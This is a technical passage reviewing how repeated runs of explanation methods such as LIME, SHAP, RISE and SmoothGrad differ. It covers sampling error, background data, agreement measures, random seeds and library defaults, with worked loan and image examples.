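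The original LIME first chooses K features with Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. It then fits the linear model again with only those features. A feature just below the cutoff therefore gets no coefficient, and the reader cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant one.

### Which features LIME selects in repeated runs

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*) reran LIME on the same inputs and counted how often it selected each feature. Of the three sources of uncertainty they distinguish, only random sampling makes explanations vary between reruns. The other two are the choice of settings, such as the sampling width, and the data point itself, because explanations make the model look more believable on some data points than on others.

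Their first experiment used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree used features 0 to 2 to split the data into six regions. In each region, three features determined the label, so the researchers knew which features mattered locally. They trained a random forest on the data, chose one point from each region, and ran LIME 100 times per point, recording the three features it selected.

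Different runs sometimes selected different features. LIME also tended to select the features that split the data into regions, even at points where other features determined the label. When the researchers made the sampling width ten times smaller for one such point, LIME recovered the three locally relevant features. More samples at the original width would have made the runs agree more, but probably on the splitting features. The sampling width helps define what LIME estimates, as the noise level does for SmoothGrad.

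Results on real data were mixed. For a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, LIME selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" for one document in all 100 runs. For another document, it selected uninformative words. In a similar test with posts about Christianity and atheism, the selected words could change from run to run.

The most stable results came from a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 50 runs for each of two high-risk defendants, LIME consistently selected juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. Zhang, Song and colleagues consider these explanations trustworthy because they agree across runs and between the two defendants. This judgement seems too generous, since their artificial data show that LIME can favour features that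 don't matter locally. The explanations also describe the random forest rather than COMPAS itself, and two defendants are too few to reveal much about COMPAS.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are features, and a coalition is a set of features that keep their values from the input being explained. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in coalition S keep those values and the background data supply the rest. The Shapley value of feature i is

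φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. In words, add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes when i joins, and average this change over every possible order. The values of all features add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average output on the background data.

Each added feature doubles the number of coalitions, and the model must run once for each pair of coalition and background row. With 100 background rows, an exact explanation for 16 features takes about 6.6 million model runs.

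*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms by how they remove features and how they estimate the sum that defines the Shapley value. Each step can involve random choices.

The first random choice is which coalitions to try. One approach adds features in random orders and averages the change in the model's output that each feature causes. Kernel SHAP draws coalitions and fits a weighted regression, much as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived so that the fit over all coalitions gives exact Shapley values. These weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 10 features, a coalition of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five, whereas LIME's coin tosses mostly produce middle-sized coalitions. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*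 (2016), regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than random orders did for two decision trees.

Kernel SHAP also forces its values to add up to the correct total, so a run that overestimates one feature's value must underestimate others by the same amount overall. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the individual values are accurate.

The second random choice is which background rows fill in the absent features. Software often draws a limited number of rows from the training data, and a new run may draw different ones. These rows determine v(S), so changing them changes the Shapley values themselves, even if the program evaluates every coalition.

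### An example with three features and two backgrounds

Suppose a lender's model adds 25 risk points for missed payments and 40 points if the applicant has both low savings and a large loan. An applicant with all three gets 65 points.

One possible background row, A, has no missed payments, high savings and a small loan. Another, B, is the same except that its savings are low. The model scores both 0. The table shows the model's score for each coalition when the remaining values come from A and when they come from B.

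| Features with the applicant's values | Score with row A | Score with row B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 25 |
| Low savings | 0 | 0 |
| Large loan | 0 | 40 |
| Missed payments, low savings | 25 | 25 |
| Missed payments, large loan | 25 | 65 |
| Low savings, large loan | 40 | 40 |
| All three | 65 | 65 |

With row A, the 40 points appear only when both low savings and the large loan have joined, so whichever joins later gets them all. Each comes later in half of the orders, which gives both a Shapley value of 20. With row B, savings are low from the start, so the loan always gets the 40 points:

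| Background | Missed payments | Low savings | Large loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Row B | 25 | 0 | 40 |
| Both rows | 25 | 10 | 30 |

The rows of this table differ because they compare the applicant with different people. Someone with high savings and a small loan differs from her in both respects, while someone with a small loan but low savings like hers differs only in the loan. None of the values contains sampling error, so sampling more coalitions would not make the rows agree.

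Sampling coalitions adds error to each of these answers. Suppose a program uses row A and tries ten random orders. If the loan joins after savings in seven of them, the loan gets 28 points and savings get 12, so the loan ranks first. If the loan joins after savings in four orders in the next run, it gets 16 points, savings get 24, and missed payments rank first. Using each of the six possible orders once would give the loan and savings exactly 20 points each.

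Whether variation between background draws counts as error depends on what the analyst wants to know. Suppose half of the training data looks like row A and half like row B, and she wants the explanation for the full data, in which the loan gets 30 points. If each run draws ten rows, the loan's value varies around 30 with a standard deviation of 3.2, and missed payments rank first in about 5% of runs. With 100 rows, the standard deviation is 1 and the loan ranks first in practically every run. This variation is sampling error relative to the full data, even though each run's explanation is exact for the rows it drew.

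The number of features partly determines which of the two choices causes the variation. Hwang and colleagues, for instance, limited Kernel SHAP to 1,024 coalitions, which is enough to cover all of them for ten features but under 2% for the 16 features in the credit data.

The target also depends on how a program combines the input with background rows. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by filling in absent features with values that are plausible given the features present. To make the calculation practical, they suggest treating features as independent, so a background row supplies its values whatever the applicant's other features are. As *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) points out, this can create implausible data points, while a method that accounts for dependencies between features takes more computation and may credit features that have no influence on the model's output. Switching between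 these approaches changes the target even if the background rows and random seed stay the same.

### RISE and its random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, wanted an importance score for every pixel without relying on superpixels. Their method has these steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for each cell of a 7 by 7 grid, giving the cell the value 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden).
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a 224 by 224 piece at a random position. This is the mask.
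3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the hidden areas to black, and record the class score.
4. Repeat with N masks, and average the masks, each weighted by its score.
5. Divide the result by the average value of a mask.

RISE therefore has two random steps, the coin tosses and the position of the cut. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They chose a coarse grid for two reasons. Tossing a coin for every pixel would allow far more possible masks and so require more samples, and tiny changes scattered over an image can disturb a classifier. Even a 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion patterns, before counting the different positions of the cut.

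According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), RISE estimates roughly the average score over masks that keep a pixel visible. LIME estimates a closely related quantity. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if all copies have equal weight, a superpixel's LIME coefficient approaches twice the difference between the average score when it is visible and the overall average as the number of samples grows. RISE and LIME would therefore rank patches identically with unlimited samples if they hid the same patches in the same way.

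Their sampling errors would still differ. RISE divides by the expected value of the masks, not by how often each pixel was visible. For a broken classifier that outputs 0.9 for every image, RISE with unlimited samples would give every pixel the value 0.9. In a run with 4,000 masks, some pixels happen to be visible more often than others, so their values vary with a standard deviation of up to about 0.014. If the software stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, the heatmap shows bright and dark regions even though the model ignores the image. For the same classifier, LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad would return exactly zero everywhere.

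This helps explain why RISE needs thousands of masks. If scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, RISE needs at least seven times as many model runs as LIME with equally weighted samples to compare two unimportant patches with the same precision. This calculation assumes that both methods use the same patches and hide each one independently. RISE actually uses smooth, shifted masks, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

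RISE's noise tends to form soft patches rather than the scattered dots seen in SmoothGrad maps. Each grid cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so neighbouring pixels are usually visible in the same masks and share much of their error. A viewer could mistake these patches for parts of an object more easily than scattered dots.

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE sometimes gives noisy maps because it uses a limited number of masks, especially when objects vary in size. They also report that RISE is robust to the randomness of the masks, based on a test of whether the brightest pixel falls inside the marked object. On one set of photos, VGG16's average accuracy in this test was 87.33%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points over three runs. But an average over many photos can stay almost constant while the maps of individual photos change, because errors on different photos partly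 cancel out.

### SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME

SmoothGrad changes every pixel slightly, whereas image LIME and RISE remove whole regions, so their maps normally have different targets. But Agarwal and colleagues found a version of LIME, called C-LIME, that has the same target as SmoothGrad. C-LIME adds normally distributed noise to every feature and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs. It doesn't use superpixels, closeness weights, a penalty or a short list.

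C-LIME and SmoothGrad share a target but may need different numbers of samples. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a sufficient number grows with d·ln(d) for C-LIME and with ln(d) for SmoothGrad, where d is the number of features. One reason is that a single gradient contains a slope for every feature, whereas a single model output is one number. A regression on a colour image with 150,528 values would need more than 150,000 outputs just to have a unique solution. Ordinary LIME avoids this by grouping pixels into superpixels.

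Experiments by Agarwal and colleagues agree with the theory on this point. SmoothGrad's explanations for similar inputs were closer to each other than C-LIME's and became stable sooner, at about 200 samples. Both methods converged more slowly for a bankruptcy model with 86% accuracy than for a better-trained version with 96%. Contrary to the theory, C-LIME needed fewer samples when there was less noise. In the theory, the number of samples sufficient for C-LIME grows as the noise approaches zero, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the worst-case assumptions in their proof.

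In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) takes the shared target to suggest that, on average, the choice between hiding inputs and using gradients does not meaningfully distinguish explanation methods. The result does not support such a broad claim, because it applies to C-LIME, not to the LIME that most people run, and requires a model without sudden jumps. For example, if a decision tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 when a feature passes zero, its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. SmoothGrad would therefore return 0 in every run, while C-LIME would find a clear upward slope near the jump, though the exact slope would vary from run to run.

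## How much repeated explanations differ

Two runs of the same method can look nearly identical by one measure and very different by another. Suppose SHAP explains one loan decision twice:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Savings | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Debt | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Loan size | 0.03 | 0.05 |

No value changed by more than 0.02, but age and savings fell from second and third in run 1 to fourth and fifth in run 2. An applicant shown only the top three reasons would see two of them replaced, even though a developer comparing the values would probably call the method stable.

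### Measures of agreement

The next table applies five common measures to these two runs. The sixth, structural similarity (SSIM), works only on images.

| Measure | What it compares | Result here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (for images, pixel distance) | The scores themselves: the square root of the summed squared differences | 0.04 | Changes of rank |
| Cosine similarity | The proportions between scores, whatever their overall size | 0.98 | Changes in small scores when a large one stays the same |
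| Spearman correlation | The ranks of all features | 0.20 | The size of the changes, and which ranks matter to the reader |
| Top-k overlap, with k = 3 | Which features are in the top three | 1 of 3 | The order within the top three, and everything below it |
| Rank-biased overlap (RBO) | The top-k overlap at every k, with more weight on the top | 0.81 | The size of the changes |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images | – | Whether a changed spot matters to the reader |

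Whether a distance between two explanations is large depends on the size of their scores. A change of 0.04 is small if the largest score is 0.20 but large if it is 0.05. Pixel distance and Spearman correlation also compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position. If a map of fine dots shifts sideways by one pixel, the two versions can have a large distance and a low correlation even though a viewer sees the same picture.

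Spearman correlation gives every rank the same weight, which is a problem for a map with 50,000 pixels. The order of the many unimportant pixels may be mostly noise, which can make the correlation low even when the bright region is stable. Conversely, if a large blank background always ranks below the object, the correlation stays high even when the order of pixels within the object changes.

Hwang and colleagues measure top-k disagreement by the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number of features on at least one list. For two top-three lists, the distance is 0 if they contain the same features, 0.5 if one differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. The distance depends on k. In the loan example, the runs share the top feature at k = 1, one of three features at k = 3, and three of four at k = 4.

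RBO avoids the choice by combining all depths. With d features and A_k as the overlap at depth k, the version that Hwang and colleagues use is

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(k−1) A_k + p^d,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to d and p = 1 − 1/d. Both lists contain the same features in the end, so RBO cannot fall to zero. For five features, even a complete reversal of the order gives 0.53, and the 0.81 in the table is therefore less impressive than it looks.

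SSIM is closer to what a viewer notices, but two nearly empty windows score close to 1, so a mostly dark map can score well even if its few bright spots move. High similarity may also come from the method rather than the model. Bansal and colleagues compared maps of two different classifiers and got an average SSIM of 0.239 for plain gradients. When they drew one of the maps with Guided Backpropagation, a method that lets only positive signals flow back through the network, the average rose to 0.377. They also compared the directions of edges in the maps, and by that measure LIME looked stable across seeds. They attribute this to every run using the same superpixels, which kept the outlines in the heatmap the same while the colours changed.

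### The repeatability coefficient

All these measures compare whole explanations. For a single score, metrology has the repeatability coefficient, which medical researchers use for scans and other measurements:

repeatability coefficient = 1.96 × √2 × s_w.

Here s_w is the within-subject standard deviation, which measures the spread of repeated measurements of the same thing. For a saliency map, the "subject" is one pixel or feature of one input. The formula includes √2 because both runs contain an error, and 1.96 because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. Two runs should therefore differ by less than the coefficient about 95% of the time.

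In the earlier example of a single ReLU, SmoothGrad with 50 samples had a standard error of 0.071 around a true value of 0.50. The repeatability coefficient is 1.96 × 1.414 × 0.071, or about 0.20, so it is not unusual for a pixel to score 0.45 in one run and 0.60 in the next. With 800 samples, the coefficient would be 0.05.

An analyst can estimate s_w from a few reruns. With two runs, the variance at a pixel is half the squared difference between its two values. The analyst averages this variance over many inputs, then takes the square root. Averaging over all the pixels of a map is riskier because some pixels vary much more than others. A single coefficient for the whole map would be too large for the background, which varies little, and too small for the pixels where the gradient jumps.

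The coefficient has the same units as the scores, so it cannot be used to rank SmoothGrad against LIME. It also does not measure changes in the order of the features. In the loan example, changes of 0.02 were enough to replace two of the top three features.

### LIME and SmoothGrad on photos

Bansal and colleagues describe *SAM* as the first systematic study of how explanations change with a method's settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet photos and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained to withstand adversarial pixel changes. All four classified every photo correctly. For each photo, they made a reference map, changed one setting, and measured how similar the new maps were to the reference.

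The table shows the average SSIM, where 1 means identical maps.

| What changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation's seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad's sample size | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion patch, by one pixel | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The LIME comparison was between the map from seed 0 and the maps from seeds 1 to 4, using 50 superpixels. A new seed changed LIME's maps a good deal, while changing the patch size of the deterministic occlusion method by one pixel hardly changed its maps (last row). SSIM values are only roughly comparable between methods whose maps look so different.

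Meaningful Perturbation has a source of randomness that the sampling methods lack, a random starting mask set by the seed. From that mask, it searches iteratively for a small area that makes the class score drop sharply when blurred. Running more steps may not make the maps from different runs agree, because each starting mask may lead to a different solution. The original version always starts from the same circular mask, which removes this variation but, according to Bansal and colleagues, biases the result towards photos with one central object.

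Meaningful Perturbation's maps, like SmoothGrad's, were much steadier for the robust networks. LIME's maps were also steadier for these networks when measured by SSIM, but not consistently by the other two measures. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the robust networks have learned to ignore small changes to pixels but not the loss of whole superpixels. The robust networks are also less accurate. The robust ResNet-50 classifies 56% of ImageNet's validation photos correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

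In *SAM*, Bansal and colleagues compared a SmoothGrad map made from 50 samples with maps made from 100, 200, 500 and 800 samples at the same noise level. With unlimited samples, these maps would all be the same, so any differences between them are sampling error. They also varied the noise level, which changes the map SmoothGrad is estimating, but they ran no test that changed only the seed.

Two separate 50-sample runs should differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as a 50-sample run differs from an 800-sample run. If s is the standard deviation of a pixel's noisy gradients, the difference between a 50-sample value and a separate 800-sample value has a standard deviation of s√(1/50 + 1/800), or 0.146s. For two separate 50-sample values, it is 0.2s. For ResNet-50, the average SSIM between two 50-sample runs with different seeds is therefore probably below 0.79.

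Consistency also varies between photos, which the averages don't show. The two kinds of network differed most on a photo whose SmoothGrad maps had an SSIM of 0.92 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.36 for the ordinary one. The ordinary network's maps for this photo still looked fairly consistent, and Bansal and colleagues expect problems mainly in applications that need pixel-level precision.

### Why average accuracy hardly changes

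The same study contains evidence that the seed matters little. Bansal and colleagues scored each map in three ways. Insertion adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image and measures how quickly the class probability rises. Deletion removes those pixels from the photo and measures how quickly the probability falls. Localisation error measures how badly the map outlines the object. They averaged each score over all the photos and checked how much the average changed when they changed a setting. Changing the number of superpixels in LIME moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed.

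Errors on different photos partly cancel out when scores are averaged, as in the accuracy test of RISE. For a single photo and ResNet-50, LIME's insertion score had a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.042 between seeds. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,735 photos divides this standard deviation by √1,735, or about 42, to give 0.001. A benchmark that ranks methods by their average accuracy can therefore use a single seed with little risk. This averaging doesn't help a person who wants to know why the classifier labelled one photo as it did.

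The scores for single photos are more informative. Scores for picking out pixels that raise the class probability varied modestly, with a spread of 0.042 around 0.72, so LIME maps that look quite different can do about equally well on this measure. Localisation error varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.16 around a mean of 0.30, so a new seed often changed where the object seemed to be.

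### SHAP on four tabular datasets

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary between reruns on four main datasets: German Credit (the source of the loan refusal described at the start), Diabetes (medical measurements), ACS Income (US census data) and Give Me Some Credit (used to predict which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments). They explained five kinds of model, from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. For every person in the test set, they ran SHAP five times with 100 randomly drawn background rows, which gives ten pairs of runs to compare. These settings were realistic, but one run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

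To judge whether a difference is large, the researchers compared it with differences between randomly generated explanations. For Euclidean distance, they randomly divided a total of 0.4 among the features, with about a third of the features getting most of it, and calculated the typical distance between two such divisions. For rankings, they generated two rankings by randomly changing the same starting order, with large changes less likely than small ones. They did this for a range of settings and used the lowest value for each measure as its threshold.

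The table gives results for FT-Transformer explained with Kernel SHAP.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs above the distance threshold | Pairs above the top-three threshold | Pairs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed within five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | about 0% | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | about 0% | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 8 | about 0% | 24% | – | – |
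| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | about 0% | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Hwang and colleagues call the contrast between the distance column and the top-three column an "illusion of stability". They are right that distance misses changes of rank, but the two thresholds are not equally strict. The top-three threshold is below 0.5, the smallest possible distance between two different sets of three. A pair therefore exceeds it if even one of the three features differs, so the 49% figure is the share of pairs whose top three features were not the same.

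The distance threshold is much harder to reach. Under their formula, it is about 0.125 for ten features. If the absolute values of a borrower's scores add up to only 0.05 in each run, the two explanations can be at most 0.10 apart, so they would count as stable even if the second run reversed the sign of every score. Such borrowers may be common in Give Me Some Credit, where only 6.7% of people fell seriously behind on payments and most predictions are presumably low.

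Checking whether the leading feature changed between runs requires no threshold. On Give Me Some Credit, it differed in 42.9% of pairs, so the disagreement there goes beyond near ties for third place. On German Credit and Diabetes, the disagreement is mostly confined to such ties, since the top three changed in more than a quarter of pairs but the leading feature in only about one in twenty.

It is unclear why repeated explanations differ so much more for one credit dataset than for the other. Hwang and colleagues point out that several features in Give Me Some Credit have small average scores, so slight changes can reorder them. However, they did not measure the gaps in score between neighbouring features for individual people, and they do not claim that the rarity of defaults is the cause.

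Choosing the background rows more carefully helped on only some datasets. The method Compress Then Explain selects 100 rows that represent the whole dataset as closely as possible. On Give Me Some Credit, it cut the share of pairs that disagreed on the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%, but it slightly raised that share on German Credit and Diabetes. Increasing the number of random rows from 100 to 1,600 had a larger effect, reducing disagreement on the top three features from 49% to 19% on Give Me Some Credit.

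Short lists of top features became very unstable when the data had many features. On Arrhythmia, a heart dataset with 278 features, the software kept only the ten features it ranked most relevant and set the rest to zero. Two runs shared about half of those ten, and the top three differed in 78 to 84% of pairs of runs.

### What the seeds controlled

Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all of the variation to the background rows, because the seed does not control which coalitions Kernel SHAP samples. They did not verify how the internal seed behaves in Permutation SHAP, another version of the method.

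This caveat matters most for German Credit, where Kernel SHAP evaluated only a small share of the coalitions. In the other three main datasets it evaluated them all, so the main random choice was the background rows. In a further test, every run used the entire training set as background. Disagreement on Diabetes fell to about 0%, but on German Credit, 9 to 13% of pairs from the two neural networks still had different top threes. The background was the same in all of these runs, so coalition sampling is the likely cause.

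They also compared rerunning SHAP with retraining the model. Retraining usually changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones, which had about 45,000 rows each. This may be because models trained on plenty of data differ less from each other, but four datasets are too few to show that dataset size is the cause.

### Confident predictions

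Confident predictions can have unstable explanations, so users can't limit their suspicion to borderline cases. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but many confident predictions also had unstable feature rankings. On Give Me Some Credit, the rankings for several kinds of model were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. A confident prediction of low risk may have only small scores for every feature, and the order of small scores changes easily.

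The loan refusal from German Credit shows how bad a single case can be. The model gave the applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. These are the scores from five runs:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
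| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

No feature reached the top three in four of the five runs. If scores are normally distributed, the range across five runs averages 2.33 standard deviations. Dividing the range for credit amount by 2.33 gives a standard deviation of about 0.03, and so a repeatability coefficient of about 0.08, twice the feature's median score. Five runs are too few for a precise estimate, but an applicant can learn very little from a score of 0.042 with that much uncertainty.

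Hwang and colleagues count a feature as stable if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs, a rule they offer as an illustration and not as a tested safety limit. The median applicant in the German Credit dataset had three stable features.

### How evaluation frameworks define consistency

Researchers have proposed many tests for explanations, but few check whether an explanation changes when the method is rerun. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the tests from 362 publications into 41 groups. Their framework includes "consistency", which requires an explanation method to produce stable results across repeated evaluations. Only two groups mainly address consistency, while 18 address fidelity, or whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They also observe that few tests come with a threshold for a good result.

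The names of the criteria also vary. *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera, 2022) uses "robustness" for how much two explanations from the same generator differ. Elsewhere, "robustness" often means that similar inputs get similar explanations, which Schiller and colleagues call "continuity".

Hwang and colleagues define an explanation as unstable if the probability that two runs differ by more than a threshold τ is at least α. This definition is precise enough for a pass/fail test, but they don't choose a value for α and report only how often pairs of runs differ by more than τ.

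Schiller and colleagues define consistency more broadly. Besides agreement across seeds, their definition requires the same explanations for any two models that always give the same outputs, even if the models are built differently. Their experiments test only agreement across seeds, which they measure with cosine similarity and Spearman correlation.

On a wine-quality dataset with 11 features, repeated SHAP explanations had a high average cosine similarity, about 0.96, but a Spearman correlation of only about 0.01, so the order of the features was practically random. For LIME the figures were 0.95 and 0.12. Integrated Gradients and LRP, which use no random sampling, scored above 0.95 on both measures.

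Another of their results suggests why. SHAP spread importance almost evenly over the 11 features, scoring 2.38 on a scale where equal scores would give 2.40. Two lists of nearly equal positive numbers always have a high cosine similarity, but small errors determine their order.

These figures do not carry over directly to ordinary SHAP explanations. Schiller and colleagues explain a model's uncertainty by scoring each feature on how much its ordinary explanation score varies across many randomised predictions. With SHAP or LIME, that variance includes the method's own sampling error, which may be similar for all features and would make their scores more alike. They acknowledge that the procedure is not valid for methods that sample, and included SHAP and LIME to see whether their tests would detect the problem. Spearman correlation detected it, but cosine similarity mostly did not.

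Spearman correlation can overstate how closely repeated explanations agree. On images of handwritten digits, all four methods that Schiller and colleagues tested scored 1.000 to three decimal places, including GradientSHAP, which samples at random. Most of each image is blank, and if the blank pixels always rank below the digit, they can push the correlation close to 1 even when the ranking of pixels within the digit changes.

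## Ways to make explanations repeatable

The easiest way to make two runs agree is to fix the random seed, which takes one line of code and no extra computing time. In the notation M = T + e, a fixed seed gives the same error e in every run, but it doesn't make e any smaller. LIME with seed 0 always produces the same heatmap for the match-stick photo, but seed 1 produces a different one, and there is no reason to prefer seed 0. Someone could also choose the seed whose map suits them.

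Fixing the seed can create a pattern that the model doesn't have. If a program resets the seed before each image, RISE uses the same masks for all of them. For the broken classifier that outputs 0.9 whatever the image, every heatmap then has its bright patches in the same places. A developer looking through a hundred of these maps could easily conclude that the network always relies on the upper left corner. With a new seed for each image, the patches would move around, and averaging the hundred maps would cut the error to a tenth. A program can avoid the false pattern by computing the seed from the image file, so that each image has its own masks but gets the same ones on every rerun.

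### What a seed controls

A program often contains several random number generators. *Reproducibility* (2018, last updated October 2025), a documentation page for the neural-network library PyTorch, tells users to seed PyTorch, Python and the numerical library NumPy separately. Some packages also create their own NumPy generators, which NumPy's global seed does not affect. The coalition seed in Kernel SHAP is similarly ineffective. A simple test is to run the method twice with the same seed. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the seed does not control every random draw.

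Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, has no seed setting for SmoothGrad. It takes its noise from PyTorch's global random number generator, whose state changes with every draw, so explaining photo B after photo A gives a different map from explaining B alone unless the user resets the seed in between. Captum also draws the noise for a whole batch of images at once, so an image's noise can depend on its place in the batch. A developer wrote in a code comment that it is "very difficult" to make the noise function deterministic.

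A fixed seed can fail to reproduce a saliency map when the image moves to another device. Captum generates the noise on whichever device holds the image, and PyTorch uses different random number generators on CPUs and GPUs, so the same seed produces different noise. The map then changes as much as it would with a new seed.

Saving the random draws is more reliable than saving the seed. For LIME with 1,000 copies and 50 superpixels, the draws take up about 6 kilobytes. The noise for a 50-sample SmoothGrad map of a colour photo takes up about 30 megabytes, which is manageable for a few important photos but inconvenient for thousands.

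### Why identical draws can still give different digits

Two runs with identical random draws can still give slightly different results, because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added, and that order can change. Single-precision numbers carry only about seven decimal digits, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). PyTorch therefore does not guarantee bit-for-bit identical results across releases, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. Even on one machine, an image's saliency map can differ slightly depending on whether the image is processed alone or in a batch.

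Timing can also affect the result. An optional feature of cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural-network operations, tries several algorithms for computing a convolution (the main operation in most image classifiers) and keeps the fastest. According to PyTorch's documentation, the timings vary a little, so the next run may pick a different algorithm even on the same machine.

PyTorch has a setting that avoids much of this. According to *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms*, the setting makes PyTorch use algorithms that always give the same output for the same input on the same software and hardware. These algorithms tend to be slower, and some operations don't have one. In that case, the program stops with an error unless the user asks for a warning instead. Many of the operations this setting affects are gradient calculations on a graphics processor, such as the gradient of bilinear resizing.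 SmoothGrad uses gradients, so it is more exposed to this problem than LIME or RISE, which need only the model's output.

Removing rounding differences is rarely worth the trouble if the aim is only a heatmap that looks the same. In the single-ReLU example, SmoothGrad's sampling error with 50 samples was 14% of the true value, while single-precision rounding affects roughly the seventh digit. The gap is smaller on recent Nvidia processors, where PyTorch by default computes convolutions in a format that keeps only about three digits of each input. Even so, rounding should change a ranking only when two features are almost exactly tied.

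A new software version can change the explanation method as well as the exact numbers it produces. According to SHAP's documentation, the automatic setting for selecting features will work differently in a future version. An analyst who reruns an old script after that update may get a different list of features, even with the same seed.

### Default settings in common libraries

Two analysts who both use default settings may not be running the same method. For SmoothGrad, Captum defaults to 5 samples and noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, while Xplique, a library from the DEEL research project, defaults to 50 samples and a standard deviation of 0.2. For Kernel SHAP, Captum's *KernelShap* documentation gives 25 samples in the function's definition but 50 in the description below it, and DEEL's *Kernel Shap* page gives 800. Captum's *Lime* page has the same mismatch between 25 and 50,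 while the R Project documents a version of LIME that uses thousands.

| Method | Library | Default number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Captum | 5 |
| SmoothGrad | Xplique (DEEL) | 50 |
| GradientSHAP | Captum | 5 |
| Kernel SHAP | Captum | 25 |
| Kernel SHAP | Xplique (DEEL) | 800 |
| Kernel SHAP | SHAP | 2,048 plus 2 per feature |
| LIME | Captum | 25 |
| LIME | R version (R Project) | 5,000 for tables and text, 1,000 for images |

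The original Python version of LIME also uses 1,000 copies for images. It accepts a seed and, according to its documentation, uses NumPy's internal seed if none is given.

Five samples are very few for SmoothGrad. In the ReLU example at x = 0, the standard error is 0.22 around a true value of 0.50. With the illustrative B/A of 25, two five-sample maps would correlate at 0.17, compared with 0.67 for 50 samples. Captum's noise level, relative to the input range, depends on how the user scales the images. ImageNet classifiers usually take pixel values with a range of about 4.4, so a standard deviation of 1.0 is 23% of the range, slightly above the recommended 10 to 20%. For a model that takes values from 0 to 1, it is 100% of the range.

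A default setting can also make reruns match only because every map is blank. The same Captum page, probably from an older version, lists a default Lasso penalty of 1.0 for LIME's regression. Lasso sets a coefficient to zero if the feature's covariance with the output is below the penalty. For a feature that is either visible or hidden and an output between 0 and 1, the covariance cannot exceed 0.25. So if the model outputs probabilities, every coefficient is zero and the map is blank in every run.

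### More samples, and when to stop

Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error itself, but halving it takes four times the computation. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to compute one set of explanations for the Give Me Some Credit dataset, so four times the computation would take about four days. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows, as they did, would take about 16 days on the same hardware if computing time grew in proportion. They also found that disagreement did not fall with every increase in background size.

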